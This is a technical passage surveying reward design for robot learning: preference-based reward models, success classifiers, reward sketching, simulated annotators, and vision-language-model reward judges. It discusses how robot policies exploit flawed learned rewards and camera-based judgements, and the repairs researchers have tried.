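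Someone also has to supply a reliable judgement of success, and this matters more as the search widens. Suppose a search compares 40 equally good policies, and the judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner's score will be about 0.22 too high on average because the search selects the luckiest result. Scoring the winner again would reveal this, but not a consistent error, such as missing a force that the camera can't show. A wider search is also more likely to find a policy that benefits from such an error.

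In the BIRD experiments, the visual judge scored some clips in which the camera hid the task's outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. The judge's average disagreement with the benchmark rose to about 0.42 on the highest-scoring policies, while the human raters' stayed near 0.23. A visual judge is therefore least useful late in a search, when the choice is between good policies.

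Supporters of automated design can reasonably answer that better search will make what a robot learns match what people want. The Meta-World results partly support this, since better search raised success there and people mostly agreed with the scores. The package-pushing example also shows that a search can correct an unwanted behaviour if its feedback describes that behaviour.

Even with better search, neither the two new recipes nor the other methods consistently combined success with natural behaviour on the harder tasks, Assistax and HumanoidBench. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger language models will widen the gap between success and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the feedback. The study did not test this prediction, because it used only one model to write the rewards.

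## Learning the reward from human feedback

Searching for better reward code still requires a reliable judgement of what the robot did. People can supply that judgement, and a program can learn the reward from their answers instead of revising code. The learned function, called a *reward model*, predicts reward from states, images or video. This suits tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to measure, such as draping a cloth neatly over a box.

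### Learning from comparisons

People struggle to score a robot's behaviour consistently on a numerical scale, but they can usually say which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such comparisons. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy practises, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the return that the reward model predicts.
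2. A program picks two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
4. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its new predictions become the policy's reward.

Nobody tells the reward model what number to give any state. Its training relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one wins a comparison:

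$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\log P(2 \succ 1)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. It then gives the first clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred. If the person agrees, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, and the gradient on the two predicted returns is almost three times as large.

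A careless click can therefore produce a large loss when the model is confident. If the predicted returns are 11 and 1, a single wrong answer produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either answer never falls below 5% and the loss from one answer stays below 3.

The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. Adding a constant to the predicted reward at every step doesn't change this difference if the clips are equally long, so comparisons cannot determine the constant. The constant is harmless when every episode has the same length, but if success ends the episode, a positive constant rewards the arm for delaying success, like the arm that holds a cube without lifting it. Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes because ending an episode when the robot falls gives the learner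 information about the task that no person provided. They also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as walking and moving a simple arm to a target. With 700 comparisons, the trained policies came close to policies trained on the tasks' own rewards. The contractors who compared the clips took three to five seconds per pair, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, using 900 comparisons they made themselves. None of these tasks required grasping.

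### Success labels and sketched curves on real arms

In 2019, learning from comparisons still looked impractical on a real arm. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh and colleagues pointed out that the 2017 experiments took tens of millions of time steps, even in simulation. Comparisons are also hard to make early in training, when both clips may show equally poor attempts. Singh and colleagues instead showed a person one camera image at a time and asked whether the task was complete.

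In this method, the reward comes from a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows success. Its training starts with 80 example images of the finished task. If the classifier never changed, the policy could exploit it by finding unfamiliar scenes that it wrongly scores as successes. At regular intervals, the program picks the recent image with the highest predicted probability of success and asks a person whether it shows the finished task. If it doesn't, the answer corrects an error that the policy was about to exploit. Asking about the images that the classifier was least sure of worked less well.

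The full method also treats images the policy has collected as failures and trains the classifier to distinguish the success images from them. A classifier that jumped from "failure" to "success" would act like a sparse reward, so the researchers also trained it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. This made its predictions change more gradually.

The table gives success rates in per cent over ten trials on a real seven-jointed arm. The policies received only camera images.

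| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Full method | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Questions only | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Automatic failures only | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Classifier that never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues trained another policy with a hand-written reward that used only the arm's own sensors. The policy was rewarded for reducing the distance between the hand and its final position. The hand moved in a straight line to the right place, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box, which the reward did not measure.

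A yes-or-no label doesn't measure partial progress. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) collected more detailed feedback by having people draw a curve underneath a video of an episode. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, represents progress towards the goal, with a marked zone at the top for success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

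Annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but often used different parts of the scale. The reward model therefore learns mainly from the order of frames within an episode. If the sketch puts frame $a$ more than 0.2 above frame $b$, the model incurs the loss

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(b) - r(a) + 0.1\}$$

For example, suppose the sketch gives two frames rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.45. The order is right but the gap is too small, so the loss is 0.05. The loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. A second loss pushes the model's reward above 0.9 for successful frames and below 0.7 for all others.

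The laboratory had stored more than 400 hours of robot video from many tasks. Once a reward model had learned a new task from a small set of sketches, it could score all the stored recordings for that task. A learning algorithm then trained a policy on the scored recordings without moving the robot. Cabi and colleagues tested two of these policies from ten starting positions in each condition.

| Task | Sketched episodes | Familiar blocks | Harder blocks and positions | New objects |
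|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a green block | 894 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack it on a red block | 1,201 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

A third policy lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 trials after people had sketched rewards for 585 episodes. Recordings of other tasks were essential, since the policies for the two block tasks failed in nearly every trial when they learned only from recordings of their own task.

Sketching takes more work than it first appears, since labelling 894 full-length episodes at 300 frames a minute would take about ten hours. In a separate experiment, a robot learned to insert a USB key with far fewer sketches. People sketched 100 demonstrations before training and about 65 more episodes while the robot practised. The success rate passed 80% within eight hours, on average over three repetitions. Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that progress curves don't suit tasks where speed matters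 or where the motion repeats, as in walking.

### Reducing the number of labels

The first clips from an untrained robot show random twitching, and a comparison between two twitches teaches the reward model little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, deal with this by letting the robot explore before anyone gives feedback. During this phase, the reward is

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

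where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the robot has already visited. Unfamiliar states earn more, so the robot learns to move in varied ways, and people can then compare clips that differ meaningfully.

PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all of the robot's past experience every time the reward model changes. The policy can then keep learning from old attempts without using outdated rewards.

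With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched a standard algorithm that received the hand-written reward on three walking and running tasks. It also matched that algorithm on six Meta-World arm tasks. With human feedback, PEBBLE learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment, although the two experiments used different learning algorithms and the researchers themselves gave the feedback. All PEBBLE experiments were in simulation.

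Since 2025, several groups have used human feedback on physical robots, often to improve policies pretrained on large datasets. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) refines pretrained vision-language-action models. An earlier method for these models compared successful attempts with failed ones, but both had to start under the same conditions, which is hard to arrange outside a simulator. The 2025 method instead learns from a person taking control to correct the robot, and treats these corrections as preferences between actions.

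A different problem arises when an attempt is better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose one robot sets a table quickly and another sets it carefully. If half the annotators prefer each, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both attempts have the same return, and the reward model learns nothing about speed or care. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name the qualities they are judging, such as speed or quality of placement, and choose a winner for each. One reward model takes the name of the quality as an input:

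$$L = -\sum_{k} \log \sigma\Big( (2y_k - 1)\big[\, r(\tau_1 \mid l_k) - r(\tau_2 \mid l_k) \,\big] \Big)$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two attempts, $l_k$ is the text describing quality $k$, $y_k$ is 1 if the person preferred the first attempt on that quality, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

The policy then learns to reproduce each recorded attempt when given that attempt's scores. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores on every quality, and can change the requested scores without retraining. Torne and colleagues report that their policies can combine traits from different recordings. In one simulated task, the recordings contained fast placements on a left peg and slow placements on a right peg, and the test was to place quickly on the right.

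Tests of the method covered two simulated tasks and four with a real arm: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, moving toast with a spatula and setting a table. On average, the method improved on success-only rewards and single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. The policy imitates recorded attempts, so it may have less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model than a policy that searches freely for the highest return. Requesting scores far above any in the recordings would weaken that protection.

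A person still has to label each new task. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reduces this work for preferences about how a robot does a task, such as where it grasps an object. A network learns from labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks to recognise which preference a demonstration follows, then labels the demonstrations of the new task. A vision-language-action policy learns from these by imitation, so the method uses no reward.

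In simulation, the recogniser was right 96.4% of the time. The policy followed the requested preference in 84.8% of cases, compared with 59.4% with ordinary fine-tuning without labels. Task success was almost the same, at 89.2% and 88.0%, so the labels mainly affected how the robot did the task. On a real robot, preference following rose from 52.5% to 92.5% across two transfers to new tasks.

### When a program replaces the person

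Testing these methods with people is slow. Evaluating one method on one task with ten training runs of 1,400 comparisons each requires 14,000 answers, or almost 16 hours at four seconds per answer. Researchers therefore often use a *simulated annotator*, a program that calculates each clip's return under the benchmark's hand-written reward and picks the clip with the higher return. The main PEBBLE results use a simulated annotator.

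Training with a simulated annotator still depends on the hand-written reward, because the annotator's answers are computed from it. In manipulation tasks, that reward usually uses the exact positions of objects. The reward model learns to predict the annotator's answers, so privileged information reaches the policy even though the reward model is never given the formula.

These judgements can be much finer than a person's. Suppose the annotator uses the $1-\tanh(10d)$ reaching reward to compare two clips of 25 steps. The hand stays 5 centimetres from the block in the first clip and 4.5 centimetres in the second. The returns are about 13.4 and 14.5, so the program always picks the second clip. A person watching a one-second video would probably not notice half a centimetre.

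The hand-written reward also provides guidance that a success test would not. If the annotator compared clips only by whether the robot had succeeded, nearly every early comparison would be a tie. Good results with a dense-reward annotator therefore show that an algorithm can reconstruct an existing dense reward from comparisons, but they are weaker evidence that it could learn the same task from people.

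A reward learned from a simulated annotator also inherits faults in the original reward. In one of the PEBBLE tasks, a simulated two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 comparisons from people to train it to walk on both. A simulated annotator based on the benchmark's reward would not have ranked walking on two legs above walking on one.

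Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make simulated annotators more realistic by adding errors. Their general formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_{i,t}$$

In this formula, $r_{i,t}$ is the hand-written reward for clip $i$ at step $t$, and $H$ is the length of the clip. A large $\beta$ makes the annotator consistent, while $\beta = 0$ makes it choose at random. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps. The benchmark uses six annotators:

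| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the higher return |
| Inconsistent | Chooses with the probability above, with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of the perfect answers |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if neither clip has a high enough return |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their returns are close |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so a step 20 steps before the end counts 12% as much as the last |

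The experiments covered two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs for each condition. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often performed poorly with the inconsistent and mistaken annotators. Softening the labels, a standard defence against wrong answers, did not help. On the four-legged walking task, ties and skipped pairs were more useful than perfect answers to every question.

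Even the inconsistent annotator detects smaller differences than a person typically would. In the example with the two hand positions, the returns differ by about 1, so 73% of the time it picks the hand that is half a centimetre closer. All six annotators also start from the correct reward at every step, so none of them models a person misled by the camera angle.

Collecting more judgments of the same comparison corrects random errors but not consistent ones, as with the false readings of a brick's height. If three people each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority is wrong in only 2.8% of comparisons. The majority is still wrong whenever the video misleads all three.

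Christiano and colleagues compared answers from people with answers from simulated annotators. On simulated robot tasks, a human answer was between half as useful and equally as useful as a simulated one, depending on the task. In Atari games, human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. But on a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

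These comparisons suggest that simulated annotators often indicate reasonably well how many labels a method needs. However, each result with human answers came from a single training run, and one of the researchers provided the answers for two of the eight robot tasks. The evidence does not show how well simulated annotators predict results for grasping or stacking, where the crucial contact can be hidden from the camera.

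### Learned rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

The gripper that only appeared to grasp, one of the cases Dharna and colleagues collected, came from the 2017 project. It shows how a policy can exploit human judgement. People judged the robot from a single camera view, so they preferred clips in which its claw was between the camera and the object, and training reinforced this behaviour.

A single image cannot always distinguish a real grasp from a claw positioned in front of the object. If the claw is 20 centimetres in front of the object on the camera's line of sight, the two overlap on the screen much as they would in a real grasp. The annotators reported what they saw, so more answers from the same view would only have made the reward model more confident in the same error.

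A learned reward can also fail when every comparison it was trained on is labeled correctly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated arm tasks. They calculated the labels from a known true reward, so human error can't explain the failure. They then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true reward, with three runs for each.

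| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The fault was in the reward model, not the learning algorithm. The learned reward gave the policies trained on it a higher return than it gave the successful policies. On the reaching task, for example, the returns were 45.0 and 3.4, respectively.

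In the feeding task, nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in centimetres in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The correct reward is $-|x|$, but a reward of $-x$ gives the same ranking whenever the spoon stays in front. The two differ only when the spoon passes the mouth. At 10 centimetres behind it, the correct reward is −10 and the wrong one is +10. The learned reward was roughly $-x$, so the arm received more reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

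In what Tien and colleagues call *causal confusion*, the reward model relies on something that accompanies success in the training clips but doesn't cause it. Measuring accuracy on unseen comparisons does little to reveal the problem, because the clips in those comparisons come from the same source as the training clips. Optimizing the policy then leads it to states that the reward model was never trained or tested on. In some of their experiments, more accurate reward models produced worse policies.

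### How well the repairs work

The OpenAI team fixed the camera problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A second camera at right angles is also a sensible precaution because it would reveal the gap between claw and object, but there is little evidence that it helps. Cabi and colleagues recorded their robot with six cameras and still found reward models that gave high scores to unwanted behaviour. They did not vary the number of cameras, so their experiments don't show whether the extra views reduced the problem.

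There is better evidence for continuing to collect labels during training. As the policy changes, people can judge the new behaviour and correct the reward model where it is wrong. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the simulated answers at the start, the resulting policies did poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

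Cabi and colleagues corrected their reward models in the same way. When a policy exploited an error in the reward model, people sketched rewards for some of those episodes, and the team trained a new reward model and a new policy. Each task usually needed two or three rounds. In the stacking task, the first policy dropped the block, the second tried to stack it and the third succeeded. The later policies also had more recorded data to learn from, so the new sketches explain only part of the improvement.

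The experiment by Singh and colleagues isolates the effect of new labels more clearly. On the mug task, adding 25 questions raised the success rate from 0% to 60% with the simple classifier and to 100% with the version that already treated the policy's images as failures, which also started at 0%. On the book task, the simple classifier still did poorly with 75 questions, but the other version improved from 60% to 100%. The exact rates are uncertain because each result comes from ten trials, but the differences on the mug task are too large to be explained by chance in the trials.

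Continued labelling requires a person to be available throughout training and can't correct an error that the person doesn't notice. If people had kept judging the claw from the original camera angle, they would have repeated the mistake in each new round of labels.

Uncertainty estimates can help decide which clips to show people. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This helped in some tasks but made results worse in others. In both the PEBBLE and B-Pref experiments, choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random when teaching a four-legged robot to walk. In the PEBBLE experiments, it had no extra benefit on two simpler tasks.

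Agreement between reward models also doesn't guarantee safety. If every training clip shows the spoon in front of the face, all three models can learn the same wrong formula and give the highest reward to a spoon at the back of the head. This may be why Singh and colleagues had more success asking about states with high predicted rewards. Those questions check the states that the policy is being trained to reach, even when the classifier is confident about them.

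A designer can also remove misleading inputs from the reward model. In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the model also received joint angles and speeds. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the robot performed much better. They knew which inputs to remove because they had the true reward. A designer without the true reward has to work out which measurements define the task, as when writing a reward by hand. A reward model that takes images also has no separate list of inputs to prune.

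Tien and colleagues found that reward models also went wrong when they lacked information that the true reward depended on. Human annotators lack some of this information too when they judge from video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on large torques from their simulated tasks because people can't see torque in a clip. An arm that learns only from comparisons of such clips could press dangerously hard on an object without annotators noticing, so a force limit would still have to come from a sensor and a hand-written rule.

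## Reward models that judge video of the robot

A reward model trained on human-labeled attempts at one task usually works only for that task. Several groups have therefore built models that can each judge many tasks and robots. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and scores how well the robot has followed it. It needs no simulator state, and a new task requires only a new instruction. Most of these models start from a vision-language model (VLM), which has already learned from internet data to connect images with words.

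*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) surveys 114 such methods and finds that their scores mean different things. A score may be the probability that the task is finished, the share of the task completed, or a judgement of which attempt is better. How accurate a score must be depends on its use. A model that chooses the better of two recordings only has to rank them correctly, while one used to train a policy has to score behaviour that nobody has recorded.

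### Three ways to turn a video into a score

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open VLM, Qwen3-VL, to grade whole episodes from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose grades after an experiment on three simulated arm tasks. Policies trained with a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's own success signal, while those trained with a learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse.

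The main difficulty was finding failures to learn from. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes could give every video a 5. Lee and colleagues created failures and partial successes by pairing successful videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success when the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short before the task was finished. Adding real attempts that people had scored brought the training set to 45,072 examples. Without the artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

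A single grade at the end says nothing about when the robot made progress. Robometer, the system that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained on more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot and from people, scores every frame. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the halfway frame should score 0.5. This target assumes steady progress and can't be used for a failed attempt. The training loss therefore has three parts:

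$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}$$

The success part trains the model to recognise when the task is complete. For the preference part, the model receives two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video follows the instruction better. These comparisons need no new human labels:

- a success beats a failure at the same task
- a video of the requested task beats a video of a different one
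- a video played forwards beats the same video with a section played in reverse, which looks like a robot undoing its work

After training, Robometer needs only one video to produce progress and success scores.

TOPReward, by Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, uses an existing VLM with no further training. A VLM writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Chen and colleagues give it the video so far and a statement that the robot in the video completes the task, and read off the probability that the next word is "True":

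$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

A probability of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives −0.7. Reading the probability directly avoids asking for a percentage, which open VLMs produce unreliably. The reward depends on the instruction. On 150 successful videos, it averaged −1.68 (corresponding to a probability of about 19%) with the right instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with instructions from other tasks.

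*Dream2Reward* (2026) learns only from successful demonstrations. It predicts how the scene should change next, then compares the actual change with that prediction to compute a score. *SOLE-R1* (2026) uses a model that reasons about the video before scoring it, and this score is the only reward for training on a robot.

### Accuracy on recorded video

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark to compare reward models. It has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every label. The table gives the average error, in grades, for some of the 22 VLMs they tested.

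| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

RoboReward had some advantage because the benchmark uses the same data sources and methods of creating failures as its training set, though with different tasks. Its accuracy also varied widely, and on videos of one two-armed robot, the larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 1.39 grades. The ranking is already dated because newer general-purpose models have replaced the ones in the table.

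Another common test checks whether scores rise from frame to frame in a successful video. This test is weak because a model that only tracked elapsed time would pass it perfectly, and the Robometer experiments show this weakness. The table compares three versions of the model on videos from three institutions that were not in its training data. Both measures have a maximum of 1, and the second is Kendall's tau, applied to failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task.

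| Training | Order of frames | Order of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The comparisons and failed attempts doubled the model's score for ranking attempts but hardly changed its score for ordering frames. A reward has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so the ranking score, in the right-hand column, matters more.

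Results also depend on who runs the test. Chen and colleagues built ManiRewardBench, which covers 130 real tasks on four robot platforms. On the benchmark's 497 successful episodes for measuring progress, TOPReward scored 0.94 for frame order and Robometer 0.86. On the Robometer team's videos, Robometer scored 0.94 and TOPReward 0.40. The videos and the exact correlation measures differed, and TOPReward is sensitive to how the prompt is formatted, but neither paper establishes what caused the reversal.

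ManiRewardBench also includes failures. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. But for this test Chen and colleagues combined several prompts, including a direct question about success, so the result doesn't measure how well the simple reward formula above works.

The survey by Liang and colleagues introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark designed to test whether reward models track progress rather than elapsed time. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled with which conditions hold at each moment and whether the camera view is good enough to judge the task. Some videos show robots that move without achieving anything, put an object in the wrong place, or meet a condition but don't maintain it.

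Of the 27 evaluators tested, the best ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter recordings, but their frame-by-frame scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but worst at detecting lost progress. *D&A* (2026) has the VLM describe complete success before it scores the video, which is meant to stop it from crediting failed attempts with progress.

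### Training a policy against the model

Tien and colleagues showed in experiments that a reward model can be accurate on recordings and still produce a poor policy when used for training, so training a policy is a harder test of the model than checking its accuracy on recordings.

Accuracy on recordings still helps predict how well a reward model will work for training. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks using reward models of varying accuracy, and found that accuracy correlated with the policies' performance (0.83). They then improved a pretrained policy on a real arm, giving one reward at the end of each episode. The table shows success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

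| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

RoboReward's rewards clearly helped on both tasks. With only 20 trials, the gaps between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance, but the gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is less likely to be.

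Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Robometer on another arm, starting from the pretrained policy π0. They also used the reward model to detect success and end the episode, so a person only had to reset the scene. On a single-stage task, training raised the success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward, measured over 20 trials per method. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

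RoboReward often gave the top grade when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and rewarded the mistake. The comparison was demanding for RoboReward because Liang and colleagues used the smaller version, and because they used its grades for shaping and for detecting success, although it was trained to grade finished episodes. But a robot that practises with little supervision needs a reward model that can do both.

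In simulation, a version of Robometer trained only on simulated tasks helped policies learn two new tasks with between a quarter and half as many samples as a success-only reward required. Policies trained with either reward eventually reached nearly 100% success. Each result is an average of five training runs.

Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward on a real arm by training a policy to copy 50 demonstrations per task, with more weight on steps after which the TOPReward score rose. This was a milder test of the model than having the policy search for a higher reward. Over ten trials, the total score, which includes partial credit, rose from 7 to 10 on two of the six tasks and increased by 3 points or less on the others.

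### A rising reward without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated Meta-World arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, an ordinary Qwen3-VL model classified the task as complete (1) or incomplete (0) from video frames, and the policy received that number as its reward. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

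The cause was false positives. The VLM often reported success too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut. On clips from three demonstrations, it gave a reward in 5.3% of cases where the task was unfinished and only 0.6% where it was complete. If the 5.3% rate held throughout a failed episode of 100 steps, the arm would receive about five rewards. Training then makes the behaviour that triggers them more common.

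The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before the policy starts training:

1. A person provides a few demonstrations, three for each simulated task, and labels each frame as complete or incomplete.
2. The program makes a clip ending at each frame, so three demonstrations of 50 frames give 150 labelled clips.
3. The VLM judges the clips using the current instruction.
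4. A second VLM receives examples of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
5. The program keeps the new instruction if it gets a better score.

The score is

$$O = \text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM correctly rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips it recognises. One extra percentage point of false positives costs as much as missing every success. The weighting is extreme, but a missed success mainly slows learning, while a false one can teach the wrong behaviour.

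An instruction that rejects every clip scores 1.00 out of 1.01, and the search rarely recovers after finding one. The program therefore runs ten separate searches and keeps the best result. The table gives the VLM's rates, in per cent, before and after the rewriting.

| Task | Successes recognised | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100 → 68.8 | 26.1 → 0 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6 → 14.9 | 5.3 → 0 |
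| Pull a box with a stick | 0 → 41.3 | 0 → 0 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3 → 6.7 | 1.4 → 0 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the search selected each instruction for working on these same clips, and expert demonstrations contain few of the strange failures that a policy produces in training.

The policy training results are better evidence. Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten training runs on each of four Meta-World tasks and report that Demo2Reward increased success rates by up to 40% over the original instructions. On the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it performed almost as well as training with the true reward. But the VLM judged only the end of each episode, which already gives a policy fewer chances to collect false rewards. The results therefore don't show that a new instruction would have fixed the policy that received a reward at every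 step.

RoboReward didn't produce consistent success on these tasks, despite its good results on real arms. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that a model trained on video of real robots may not transfer well to simulated images. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't remove the need to test a reward model in the setting where it will be used.

In another experiment, a real arm trained to put a lid on a pot, with three runs per method. After about 100 episodes, the success rate with Demo2Reward was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written reward.

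Designers can read the new instructions, but they cannot reliably predict from the wording what the VLM will reward. One instruction for closing a box required the robot to lift it off the table, which was not part of the task. Policies trained with alternative instructions like this one still reached similar success rates.

The survey by Liang and colleagues describes CriticHack, which found that training a policy against a fixed learned reward can increase both its success rate and how often it fails by choosing the wrong object. An average success rate would not show the increase in wrong-object failures.

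### What a camera cannot settle

A better instruction can help a VLM interpret an image, but it can't add information that the image lacks. Robometer lists contact force, grasp stability and compliance (how much something gives under pressure) among the things its model can't measure directly. A gripper holding a rigid mug looks much the same at 3 newtons as at 30, so the model may detect a weak grasp only after the mug has slipped.

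The robot's hand can also hide the contact from the camera, as in the early experiment where the claw only appeared to grasp the object. None of the 27 evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K flagged when the view needed to judge the outcome was missing, so a designer can't count on a reward model to leave such videos unscored.

Exact alignment is hard to judge from video even when nothing blocks the view. Gumbsch and colleagues gave their VLM images 224 pixels wide. If such an image covers 60 centimetres of table, each pixel covers about 2.7 millimetres. An error of half a millimetre, which could stop a peg from entering a tight hole, is then less than a fifth of a pixel. Chen and colleagues warn that TOPReward may give noisy scores on tasks that involve precise alignment or small objects. A closer camera would help, unless the gripper blocked its view during the insertion.

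Models can also miss short events. Demo2Reward's VLM receives five frames per episode, about 25 steps apart in a 100-step episode. If the arm hits the table between two frames and nothing visibly moves, the frames don't show the collision.

Touch sensors can supply some of the missing information. *TaRL* (2026) learns a reward from touch readings recorded during demonstrations and uses it as a shaping term. This raised success from 37% to 97% at picking up a cube on a real robot, and from 34% to 56% at threading a nut in simulation. Combining touch with a visual reward improved performance further.

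*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about policy inputs, though from only one robot and one training seed. Cameras guided the arm towards contact, and touch helped once contact began. Sensors in the fingers or wrist also travel with the robot, so it can still use them to compute a reward outside the laboratory.

A hand-written check works better than a video model when a sensor measures the relevant quantity, such as a door's angle or the force on the arm, and the designer knows the acceptable range. In the pot experiment, the hand-written success test only checked whether the hand was within a few centimetres of a target position. This was reasonable while the gripper held the lid, but the test would not detect a lid that had slipped. A video model is more useful for checking whether the robot chose the right object or draped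 a cloth over a box.

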